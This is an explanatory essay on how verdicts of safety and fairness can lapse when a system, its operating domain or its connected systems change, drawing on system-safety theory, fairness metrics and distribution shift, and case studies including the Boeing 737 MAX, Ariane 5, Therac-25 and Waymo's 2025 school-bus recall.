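# How safety and fairness erode when a system, its setting or its connected systems change

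## What does it mean to say that safety and fairness can change?

A technical system is safe when it is free from unacceptable risk of harm, and fair when it does not treat groups of people differently without justification. Engineers, auditors and regulators usually judge both before a system goes into use. They often report simply that "this system is safe", meaning that this version of the system is safe enough in this operating domain and with these connected systems. A verdict of fairness is specific to the same three things. The operating domain is the set of places, people, tasks and conditions in which the system's makers intend it to work. Connected systems are the other software, infrastructure, organisations and people that it relies on or acts on.

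A verdict that a system is safe or fair can become false when the system, its setting or its connected systems change. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) describes a change to the system itself. Before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, NASA adopted a new type of putty and new leak checks for the booster seals without adequately verifying that the joints still met their safety constraints. The setting can also matter when the system stays the same. *Sustaining Security and Safety in ICT* (Mühlberg, 2022) gives the example of a processor that runs safely at outdoor temperatures in Belgium but not in Ethiopia. Even in Belgium, the verdict holds only while summers stay as cool as the designers assumed. Similarly, control software that is secure enough on a factory's isolated network may not be secure enough on a public one, where an attacker can alter or replay its messages.

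### Safety as an emergent property

In engineering, this claim comes from system safety, a discipline that American aerospace engineers began in the 1950s, largely for military aircraft and ballistic missiles. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, gave it its best-known modern form. She calls safety an emergent property, meaning one that arises from the way the parts of a system interact and that no part has by itself. Her example is a valve in a chemical plant. An engineer can test the valve alone to work out its reliability, the probability that it will behave as specified over time and under given conditions, but can't say whether it is safe without knowing the plant and the other parts around it. Similarly, a gun that is reliable and safe when fired in an empty desert is just as reliable but no longer safe when fired in a crowded mall.

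Leveson acknowledges in a footnote that this contrast is slightly oversimplified, since heat or magnetic interference can also affect a component's reliability. Still, an engineer can define and measure basic reliability in isolation, but not safety.

People usually study a complicated machine by taking it apart. This works if each part behaves the same alone as it does in the whole, there is no feedback between the parts, and their interactions are simple. These assumptions often fail in systems with a lot of software and people. Leveson (2026), in *Safety-III*, applies this argument to hospitals. Laboratory testing can go wrong because the analysis is poor, but the adverse events hardest to prevent come from flawed communication between the laboratory and the physician, perhaps through an electronic record system.

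Recent papers extend the idea to groups of AI agents. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, models such a group as a dynamical system in which each agent turns the messages it has seen into a new judgment. The order of these steps generally affects the result, so the same agents can reach a different answer when a developer changes which of them responds first. This follows from the model of interaction, but how much order matters in a given product has to be measured. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) argues on similar grounds that testing outputs in isolation is not enough for networks of language models.

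Safety engineers control hazards. Leveson defines a hazard as a state of the system that, in bad enough conditions, leads to harm. For example, the hazard is an aircraft flying too close to a mountain, not the mountain alone. The definition excludes states that the system must be in to do its job. Air traffic control involves having aircraft in the air, so the hazard there is two aircraft closer together than the minimum separation. The definition also does not mention failure, because a hazard can arise while every component works as specified.

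Harm therefore needs both a hazard and the conditions that turn it into a loss, and those conditions can change even when the hazard doesn't. A company may build a dangerous chemical plant far from any town, and over the years people settle nearby for jobs or cheap land. A toxic release is as likely as before, but now it would hurt people. Whether the plant has become less safe depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. The plant's designers don't control housing, so Leveson has them define the hazard as an uncontrolled release. A government with power over zoning has reason to draw the boundary wider and treat the use of the surrounding land as something to control.

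### Fairness and the portability trap

Fairness researchers have criticised their own field on similar grounds. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argues that fairness belongs to social and legal systems such as employment and criminal justice, and that ascribing it to a tool inside them is a category error. The paper describes five "traps". The most relevant to change is the portability trap, in which people take a solution designed for one social context and use it in another, where it may mislead or do harm. Programmers learn to value code that runs anywhere, and machine learning encourages this because the same method of sorting cases into two classes seems to fit reoffending, loan default and bad hires. Even two court jurisdictions may differ enough in their local concerns about fairness that a tool does not transfer well between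 them.

Whether a tool is fair depends partly on how people use it, as bail decisions show. A vendor may promise that, if a court uses certain thresholds for low, medium and high risk, the racial disparity in treatment will stay below some percentage. But judges receive the score as a recommendation and do not follow it consistently. A judge who follows it only some of the time is in effect using different thresholds, for which the promise is much weaker. If the judge's choice of when to depart from the score is biased, the promise may not hold at all.

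Fair components do not guarantee a fair system either. *Science and Technology Studies*, an online text about these traps, summarizes this as "Fair + Fair ≠ Fair". Suppose that two screening stages each pass half of the applicants from each group. If the stages pass the same half of group A but opposite halves of group B, half of group A gets through both stages and nobody from group B does.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies the engineering tradition to the same problem, using predictive policing as its example. Developers can adjust a crime-prediction model until its outputs pass a test for bias. If officers then use their discretion to make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already over-police, the system still discriminates, and the arrest records may become training data for the next model. Following Leveson, Dobbe recommends drawing the system's boundary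 wide enough to include where the data come from and how the police use the predictions.

### How researchers measure fairness

Saying that fairness has changed requires a measure of it. *Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, reduces dozens of proposed fairness criteria to three families. In the formulas below, A is a person's group, Y is the true outcome (1 for a true case), Ŷ is the model's decision and R is its risk score.

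- **Equal selection rates:** P(Ŷ=1 | A=a) is the same for every group. Example: a bank approves 40% of applicants from each group.
- **Equal sensitivity:** P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A=a) is the same for every group. Example: a screening programme finds 80% of tumours in Black patients and 80% in white patients. The full criterion in this family also requires equal false positive rates, the share of non-cases that the model wrongly flags.
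- **Equal calibration:** P(Y=1 | R=r, A=a) = r for every score and group. Example: of the people with a score of 30%, three in ten go on to reoffend, whichever group they belong to.

A fairness gap is the difference between two groups on a chosen measure. The gap on one measure can change while the gap on another stays the same. For example, suppose a model detects 80% of true cases and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else in each of two groups. If half of each group are true cases, every gap is zero. Then the share of true cases in group B falls to 20%, and nothing else changes.

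| | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 45% | 45% | 24% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Share of flagged people who are true cases | 89% | 89% | 67% |

An auditor who tracks sensitivity will report no change, while one who tracks selection rates will report a new gap of 21 points. The last row, the yes-or-no counterpart of calibration, shows a gap of 22 points.

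A better model cannot entirely remove this kind of conflict. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proved that a risk score cannot meet three conditions at once: it is calibrated within each group, the true cases in both groups get the same average score, and the non-cases in both groups get the same average score. The only exceptions are when prediction is perfect or when both groups have the same base rate (share of true cases).

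The best-known dispute over this concerns COMPAS, a score that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica showed that it falsely assigned a high risk to Black people significantly more often than to white people, as *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (2021) recounts. Northpointe, its maker, defended it as equally accurate across groups. Both sides could be right about the numbers, since a given score did correspond to a similar probability of reoffending whatever the person's skin colour.

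Closing one gap between groups can also open another. *Classification* compares lending rules on 2003 American credit data covering about 174,000 people. A false positive here is an accepted applicant who then falls seriously behind on payments. A rule that equalised acceptance rates gave the Black group a false positive rate more than three times that of the Asian group.

### Distribution shift

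The falling base rate in group B is one instance of a more general problem. A model learns from past cases, and the standard theory treats the population behind them as one fixed probability distribution over pairs (X, Y), where X is what the model observes about a case and Y is the outcome. In this view, as *Classification* puts it, "the distribution is immutable", while real populations change, sometimes rapidly. A distribution shift is a difference between the data on which developers built or tested a model and the data it now meets. Its basic forms are:

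- **A change in P(X), or covariate shift.** The mix of cases changes, while each kind of case carries the same risk as before. Example: a hospital begins to admit younger patients.
- **A change in P(Y), or label shift.** The outcome becomes more or less common, while true cases look the same as before. Example: flu spreads in winter, with its usual symptoms.
- **A change in P(Y given X), or concept shift.** The same observations now point to a different outcome. Example: a symptom that used to mean a cold now often means a new virus.

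Real changes often mix these forms, but the distinction is useful because each form damages different measures. Suppose a model gives 50 patients a 90% risk of illness and another 50 a 30% risk, both figures are right, and doctors follow up everyone above 50%. On average, 60 of the 100 patients will be ill and the doctors will find 45 of them, a sensitivity of 75%. If the mix changes to 10 patients at 90% and 90 at 30%, an average of 36 will be ill and the doctors will find nine. Sensitivity falls to 25%, even though the risk estimates are still right and the model is still perfectly calibrated. If the mix changes in only one of two groups that started out alike, the result is a fairness gap of 50 percentage points in sensitivity. The label shift in the table, by contrast, left sensitivity unchanged but altered the chance that a flag was correct. A concept shift generally breaks calibration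 and may also reduce sensitivity.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2020) describes a case that fits concept shift, though it does not use the term. IBM's Watson system recommended cancer treatments based on official guidelines and published studies. In 2018, specialists revised the lung cancer guidelines because of a new drug for tumours with a specific genetic mutation. The regulator had approved the drug on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. The right advice for some patients had changed, but four cases were too few to change Watson's predictions.

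This notation misses some changes. Selbst and colleagues object that the statistical techniques for moving a model between settings represent context only as a shift in the joint distribution of X and Y. Two tools could face the same distribution and make the same errors, yet deserve different judgments about their safety and fairness because the errors have different consequences. A résumé screen that wrongly passes a candidate leads to an unnecessary interview, while a bail tool that wrongly flags a defendant may keep a person in jail.

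### Changed property, late discovery, changed standard

People say that a system "has become unsafe" in very different situations. Safety really did change in the case of the houses around the chemical plant, because the chance of harm went up. The Mars Polar Lander's software treated noise from a sensor as a sign that the craft had reached the surface, and shut down the descent engines. Leveson classes this as a design error. The descent exposed a flaw that was already in the software, so safety had not eroded.

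A run without accidents can cause the same confusion in reverse. Leveson observes that people take it as evidence that risk has fallen, when only their perception of risk has fallen. Their overconfidence can then change their behaviour in ways that raise the risk, which is one way systems migrate towards accidents.

The standard for judging a system can also change while the system stays the same. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, describe how the meaning of "safety" has widened. They borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it for the gradual widening of harm-related concepts such as bullying and trauma. They start from the usual definition in safety science, which is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. The word has since expanded horizontally, to cover new kinds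 of harm such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and vertically, to cover milder harms such as lowered emotional wellbeing. A chatbot that leaves some regular users anxious or dependent might have passed under the older threshold, which counted death, injury and severe psychological damage, but might fail today even if the model, its users and their rate of distress had not changed.

Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the widening is progress or regress. They also think that AI technology itself drives much of it, by producing harms that older systems could not. So a new standard and a real change often arrive together, and the paper does not offer a way to tell how much of a given alarm is due to each. Standards of fairness also change. Selbst and colleagues point out that legislation and court cases change the legal definitions, and that advocacy and culture change social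 norms. A new legal definition differs from fairness drift, which is a change over time in a measured gap after deployment.

Investigators can tell these explanations apart by holding the criteria, the version or the conditions fixed. If the system does worse on the original criteria under present conditions than it did at first, the property has changed. If a better test of the same criteria finds the defect in the original version under the original conditions, the defect was always there. If a problem appears only under new criteria, and appears equally in the old and new conditions, the standard has changed. These comparisons require the original version, data and criteria, without which the explanations can be impossible to tell apart.

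### Guarantees that seem to hold anywhere

One can object that some guarantees do not erode. If someone proves that a program meets its specification, the program will still meet it next year and in another country, provided that nobody edits the code and the hardware runs it as assumed in the proof. A rule that a model may not use race as an input can also carry over unchanged.

However, the proof shows only that the program matches its specification, and accidents involving software usually come from flawed requirements, such as a wrong assumption about the equipment or a condition that nobody specified. A proof that a car's software applies the brakes within a set time still holds on a wet road, but the car may no longer stop in time. The theorem on fairness trade-offs is likewise always true, but it forces a choice only where base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, which depends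 on the population and the model.

A ban on using an attribute has value apart from its effect on results. Selbst and colleagues note that discrimination law is mainly procedural, so whether firing someone is illegal can depend on whether the employer did it because of race. A ban can keep a model from reading the field marked "race" in every setting, but whether the results are impartial depends on the rest of the data. *Classification* gives the example of visits to the website Pinterest, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States. One such feature reveals little, but the many features in a browsing history can together predict gender much more accurately. A supplier who adds fields to a data feed can therefore bring back the information the ban was meant to exclude, even while the ban is still in force.

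Physical design probably comes closest to a permanent guarantee. Hospitals can use tubes for medication, oxygen and nutrition whose connectors do not fit one another. Leveson ranks this above any policy against misconnection, because it eliminates the hazard, while a policy can only make it rarer. But universal connectors are cheaper and more efficient, and a purchasing department that switches to them brings the hazard back. Leveson therefore considers it part of safe operation to keep checking that the assumptions behind the analysis, design and certification still hold.

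## What did engineering accidents teach about change?

Investigators have traced several major accidents to people still relying on a safety judgment after something had changed. The design of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner changed. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, old software ran under new operating conditions. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, no longer had the hardware that had protected patients from software faults.

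### Boeing 737 MAX: a changed design

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up when the plane was already at a high angle of attack, meaning a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilts the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to bring the nose down. Two MAX aircraft crashed within five months, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, a sensor falsely indicated a high angle of attack, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

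Boeing originally designed MCAS to work only at high speeds, in conditions that airline flights don't normally meet, and to move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing extended it to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees because test pilots had found that the plane handled badly near a stall. This history comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

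The assumption that MCAS would act rarely and weakly stopped being true. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had not reviewed MCAS in detail because Boeing indicated that it would seldom activate, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). A government inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew MCAS had become more powerful but that key certification engineers did not.

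Accounts differ on how far Boeing reassessed the hazard. Aviation Week reported in *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* that the company did not re-run its safety assessments on the new logic. But the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, noted in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (NTSB, 2019) that pilots re-evaluated the hazards in a motion simulator. Boeing left the classification at "major", two levels below "catastrophic". Boeing probably repeated one test without redoing the wider analysis. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel of aviation regulators, found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* that the company had not consistently updated its hazard and safety assessments as MCAS changed.

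The simulator tests were also narrow, because Boeing moved the stabilizer as MCAS would but did not simulate the sensor failure that would trigger it. On the real flights, the same fault also set off a stall warning that shakes the control column, along with alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Following FAA guidance, Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter the movement, and it estimated a typical reaction time of about four seconds. In 2012, one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and found the result catastrophic. The assumption about pilots was therefore doubtful even before the redesign, which increased how far the stabilizer could move while they worked out what was wrong.

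On the Lion Air plane's previous flight, a different crew faced the same sensor fault. They switched off the electric motor that moves the stabilizer, trimmed the plane by hand and landed safely. On the next flight, with the same fault, MCAS activated more than 20 times, the crew lost control and the plane crashed. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*), so the enlarged MCAS was not the only cause.

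Several people came close to noticing the problem. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS, which used only one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. In June 2016, after a test pilot found MCAS undoing his adjustments, engineers discussed false sensor readings and concluded that MCAS did not need a redesign. Boeing later told the House committee that its experts had expected crews to manage with familiar techniques.

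The FAA also had a chance to review the change. On the day Boeing's managers approved the redesign, the company's chief technical pilot asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew's manual. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The committee could not determine whether the pilot knew about it. Boeing maintains that it repeatedly told the FAA about the wider operating range and that FAA staff observed it in flight tests.

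The certification rules made it easier to miss the change. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. The manufacturer of a derivative has to reassess only what it changes and the areas those changes affect. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed this process. It also concluded that the process worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects or human factors.

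### Ariane 5: a changed operating domain

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its maiden flight on June 4, 1996, about 39 seconds after the start of main engine ignition. Nearly the same guidance software was flying on Ariane 4 without this failure. In *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board (1996) reconstructed what happened:

1. The inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement, was still running a function that aligns its sensors before launch. The function had no use after lift-off.
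2. The function calculated a value related to horizontal velocity and tried to convert it into a 16-bit whole number, which cannot exceed 32,767. The value was too large, and the conversion failed.
3. The specification required the unit to shut down after any such error. The backup unit ran identical software and had already shut down for the same reason, a fraction of a second earlier.
4. The main computer treated a diagnostic pattern from the failed unit as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket turned so sharply that it broke apart.

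The design team had analysed this kind of error and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80%, reasoning that those three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. This was correct for horizontal velocity on Ariane 4, which could not reach the limit while the alignment function was running, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster.

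The function was left over from Ariane 4, where it let launch teams restart a countdown quickly after a late hold, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it. The Board presumed that the project kept the function because people thought it unwise to change software that worked well. That is often a good rule, but here leaving the software alone also kept an assumption made for Ariane 4.

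Comparing the planned trajectory with the software's limit could have revealed the problem, but the Board saw no evidence that anyone had done this. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the guidance unit's specification, so the supplier, which tested against that specification, never tried it. The test planners originally meant to include the real guidance units in full flight simulations, but in 1992 they decided to use software models instead, partly because they considered the units already qualified. After the accident, investigators ran the real software with the real trajectory and reproduced the failure.

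The duplicate unit did not help because the engineers had designed the backup for random hardware faults, which rarely affect two units at once. Two copies of the same program, however, will fail together when they receive the same unexpected input.

### Therac-25: changed surroundings

The Therac-25 treated tumours with beams of electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, and some of them died. The standard investigation is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993).

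The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had built the Therac-20 with independent circuits to monitor the electron beam and mechanical interlocks to prevent unsafe operation. For the Therac-25, it relied more on software for this protection and left out some of the hardware. It also reused some code from earlier machines. After the accidents, related faults were found in the Therac-20's software, but they had injured nobody because that machine still had its interlocks.

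When the interlocks were removed, the software lost a connected system. The comparison between the two machines is imperfect because AECL also gave the newer software more to do. But the related faults show how a program can look safe for years because something else is catching its errors.

AECL assumed that the software could protect patients without that help. Its safety analysis of March 1983 left out any remaining programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, but did not justify the figure. The analysts also assumed, correctly, that software does not wear out, but it may still become unsafe in a machine with fewer interlocks.

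Hospitals and regulators raised concerns early. After the first accident, in Marietta, Georgia, the hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it out. Three days later, the company's engineers told him that it could not. In November 1985, Canada's radiation protection bureau asked for more hardware interlocks. The following February, AECL told a clinic in Yakima, Washington, that an overdose was impossible and that there had been no other incidents. A clinic in Ontario had notified AECL of one the previous July, and three more overdoses followed after AECL's assurance to Yakima.

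AECL eventually added a circuit that shuts off the beam after a single pulse if it detects an unsafe level of radiation. Leveson and Turner explain that this protection does not depend on the software being right. Other manufacturers may not have kept that independence, since Leveson observes in a later retrospective, *The Therac-25*, that software often controls the hardware backups still in use.

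Unlike most software accidents, the Therac-25 accidents involved coding errors as well as flawed requirements, as Leveson and Turner point out. Ariane 5 was more typical because its supplier did what the specification required.

### Rasmussen's model of drift

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, proposed a general explanation for why organisations end up taking such risks. In a 1997 paper he pictured an organisation's way of working as a point that moves around within three boundaries:

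- **Economic failure.** Beyond this boundary the organisation costs too much to run and cannot survive.
- **Unacceptable workload.** Beyond this one the staff cannot, or will not, keep up with the work.
- **Acceptable safety.** Beyond this one the work is no longer safe, and an accident can happen.

In Rasmussen's model, a point represents how people are doing a job. It moves as they try different methods, because rules never fix every detail. Managers push it away from economic failure by asking for more output at lower cost. Staff push it away from unacceptable workload by looking for easier methods. Both pressures tend to move the point towards the safety boundary. According to the original caption to Rasmussen's diagram, reproduced in *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021), behaviour "will very likely migrate toward the boundary of acceptable performance". Safety campaigns push the other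 way, but the cost and workload pressures continue after a campaign ends.

Suppose a hospital pharmacy requires two people to check every high-risk dose. In a busy month the staff skip the second check on routine orders, and nothing goes wrong. Waiting times fall, so the manager budgets for one fewer pharmacist. The doctors, who believe two people are still checking, review their own prescriptions less carefully. Each decision saves time or money and does no visible harm until everyone misses a wrong dose. The safety boundary has moved as well, because skipping a check in the pharmacy is more dangerous once the doctors have become less careful.

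One of the central lessons of Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* is that systems tend to migrate towards higher risk. Because the pressures behind this migration are familiar, designers can foresee it and either design the system to resist it or watch for signs of it during operation. Engineers have since applied the model beyond traditional industry. Hatch (2024), in *Defence at the Boundary of Acceptable Performance*, uses it to describe the pressures on people who keep large computer services running.

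In a sociological study of how American fighter pilots shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, Scott Snook used the term "practical drift" for the gradual separation of local practice from written procedure. Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift* explains that, in Snook's account, local units adapt rules to suit their own conditions and so break away from the central design. The danger comes when units that have adapted separately have to work together, each expecting the others to follow the original rules.

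Diane Vaughan's term "normalization of deviance" comes from her study of the *Challenger* disaster. Engineers saw damage to the booster seals that the design did not allow for. Because the shuttle kept returning safely, they gradually came to treat this evidence of danger as normal and the risk as acceptable.

The records of the 737 MAX clearly show economic pressure. Boeing wanted pilots of earlier 737s to be able to fly the new plane without simulator training. A 2013 entry in its compliance database described every new buzzword as a cost to the company and to airlines, because manuals and training would have to change. Employees planned to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing function called Speed Trim, because emphasising that it was new might lead to more certification work and training. Leveson and Turner likewise describe companies deciding that hardware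 interlocks were not worth the expense.

Ariane 5 fits Rasmussen's model less well. It was on its first flight, so its operators had no chance to drift, and one mismatch between the software and the trajectory was enough to destroy it. Even for the MAX, the redesign happened at a known meeting on a known date. The model is more useful for explaining why people skip a reassessment after changes like these than for explaining the changes themselves.

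### Can anyone see drift before an accident?

Critics object that drift is visible only in hindsight. Dobbe says hindsight bias leads investigators to focus on what an operator did wrong rather than on what would have seemed logical at the time. The theory of drift is especially open to this problem because Rasmussen himself, according to Psych Safety's summary of *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, held that people never follow rules to the letter. If so, an investigator will find broken rules after any accident, but could also have found them in organisations that never had one. Case studies of disasters leave out those organisations, so they cannot show how often the same shortcuts do no harm.

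There were real warnings before these accidents, and people wrote several of them down, but they are much easier to pick out now. The House committee received an estimated 600,000 pages of records about the MAX, from which its staff drew a handful of emails whose writers had foreseen trouble. The Ariane Board acknowledged that reviewers in a programme of that size successfully handle thousands of potential failures, and that an error like this one is not easy to detect.

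The safety boundary is also hard to measure. Rasmussen's diagram has no units and doesn't show what to count or how close is too close. In *The role of the STAMP model in the emergence of AI perils*, Chatzimichailidou, Dokas and Guo (2024) raise this problem for AI, asking how anyone can introduce a safety management system without knowing the boundaries of acceptable performance. In software, a measurement can also change when the risk does not. For example, if a team splits one program into two that each log their own errors, the error count may rise.

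This objection is stronger for organisations than for individual components, because nobody has a figure for the point at which a company has cut too many reviews. On Ariane 5, by contrast, the relevant limit was exactly 32,767, and engineers could have calculated how close the new trajectory would come to it. The limit for MCAS was rougher but still numerical. Aviation Week explains that certification treats certain failures as catastrophic if pilots take at least ten seconds to counter them.

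Leveson's answer is to use leading indicators, signs of rising risk that appear before an accident. She would derive them from the assumptions behind the safety analysis. The pharmacy, for example, could record the share of high-risk doses that get a second check and agree in advance on a level that would prompt action. This largely meets the hindsight objection, because the staff choose the measure and the limit before they know the outcome. But it works only for assumptions that someone has identified, and the Ariane partners had left the crucial one out of their specification.

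Another reply is to simulate the theory, as Morrison and Wears (2017) did in *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*. They turned Rasmussen's account into a system dynamics model, a set of equations in which quantities such as pressure and performance affect one another over time. In a variety of scenarios, the simulated organisation drifts towards the boundary and can end up at very high risk of a catastrophic failure. This supports the claim that ordinary pressure to perform is enough to produce drift. Researchers can also use the model to try out safety policies. But its equations come from Rasmussen's description, so their agreement with that description is not independent evidence for it. A real test would measure drift in many organisations before anyone knew which of them would have an accident.

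## How can a software update make a system less safe?

The kind of drift Rasmussen described can take years, but a software update can change how thousands of machines behave within days, and can make them worse at something they used to do well. After Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, released such an update in August 2025, some of its cars began to stop for school buses and then drive past them while the buses still had their stop signs out.

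### The Waymo school-bus recall

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop sign on an arm that swings out from the side. In Texas, drivers must stop when a bus shows these signals and stay stopped until it turns them off. Waymo explained why its cars were breaking this rule in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator:

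1. The software already had a feature to keep cars from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses.
2. The release of August 20 changed the method for predicting what other road users intended to do.
3. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle.
4. The old feature then moved the car on, past the bus.

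The prediction that the car was blocking the bus was wrong, because a bus that is loading children isn't trying to leave. But the error was dangerous only because of how the older feature used the prediction.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the August release broadly |
| September 22 | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then proceeds before the stop arm is in |
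| October | Engineers looking into a rise in such events find the cause |
| October 30 | A safety committee approves a fix outside the normal release schedule |
| November 5–17 | The fix reaches all affected cars |
| December 2 | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| December 10 | Waymo files the recall |

The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault, all between September 25 and November 14, and of no collisions. In her email *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it planned a recall. Waymo decided on one eight days later. The cars had the new software by then, so the recall was a formal notice of a defect and no car had to go to a garage.

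Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a US Senate committee in *Written Testimony* (2026) that every software update goes through three layers of review before release. The leads of 12 assessment methods compare the system with acceptance criteria, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a board that includes Peña decides. Peña also testified that Waymo's cars had one-twelfth as many crashes that injured pedestrians as human drivers did over the same mileage. A fleet with that record can still get worse around school buses, because stopped school buses are a small part of driving.

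In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for about 30 years, points out that Waymo drove most of its 100 million or more miles on other versions of the software. Those miles therefore can't establish that the current version is safe. They are still some evidence of its safety, since successive versions probably have a lot in common, but they are weak evidence about any behaviour that an update has changed.

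The August release may not have created the whole problem. The filing states that this behaviour appeared only with that release, but schools in Atlanta had recorded nine violations since May 2025 (Education Week, 2026), so some may predate it. NHTSA had seen one media report when it opened its first investigation on October 17, over a car that drove around a stopped bus in Atlanta. Even so, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) judged earlier incidents likely, partly because the fleet was covering about two million miles a week. Waymo's engineers noticed an increased rate of such events, which suggests that some had already been happening. The cars may have made occasional mistakes around school buses for some time, with the update adding a new and more frequent one. *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for the software version behind each incident, which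 would help to settle this.

### Incidents after the fix

On November 20 the Austin school district sent Waymo a letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). The district had counted 19 school bus violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo wrote on November 5 that software updates were in place. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Fox 7 Austin reported in *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* that the district's videos of the 19 violations ran only to November 14. Waymo was still installing the new software until November 17, so the five later violations do not prove that the fix failed.

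Later incidents are stronger evidence. In early December the district provided seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. Its transportation director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed the test (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). By mid-January the district's total had reached 24 violations.

The fix may still have helped. In its November letter, the district put the average at 1.5 violations a week. It counted five more over the next two months, or a little over one every two weeks, though schools were closed for part of that time. The lower rate fits Waymo's statement that performance had improved, but violations continued.

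One reason may be that the violations had several causes. Koopman notes that in many of the videos the car did not visibly stop or slow down, whereas the filing describes cars that stopped, or were stopping, and then went on. The only remedy in the filing is the November software, so the December recall did not add a new one, although Koopman counts it as a second failed fix.

An incident on January 12, 2026 clearly involved a remote worker's mistake, not just software. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. At about 7:55 a.m., an empty Waymo car approached a bus that was picking up students in Austin and was the first vehicle to stop. The software then sent a remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car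 drove past the bus with its stop arms still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

The November fix stopped the software from prioritizing traffic flow over staying stopped for a bus. A rule like that could not have prevented this incident, because the software acted on a wrong answer about whether the bus was showing its signals. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. It has since added an incident from March 25 to the investigation, as Talk1370 reported in *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*.

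In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents the agency had identified came after the date on which Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). This does not mean that incidents became more frequent, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months and nearly a year had passed since. The inquiry will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA is keeping the total confidential and quotes Waymo as saying it has received no citations since March.

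Waymo and Koopman also disagree about how the cars compare with human drivers. Waymo said the November software made the cars better around school buses, as Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Koopman estimates they did far worse, with 24 violations from a fleet of about 200 cars, or 12 for every 100 cars, compared with roughly 1% of human drivers. That comparison is unfair to Waymo, since a taxi on the road all day meets more school buses than a private car. A better one would divide violations by encounters with stopped buses, and NHTSA has asked Waymo for that number.

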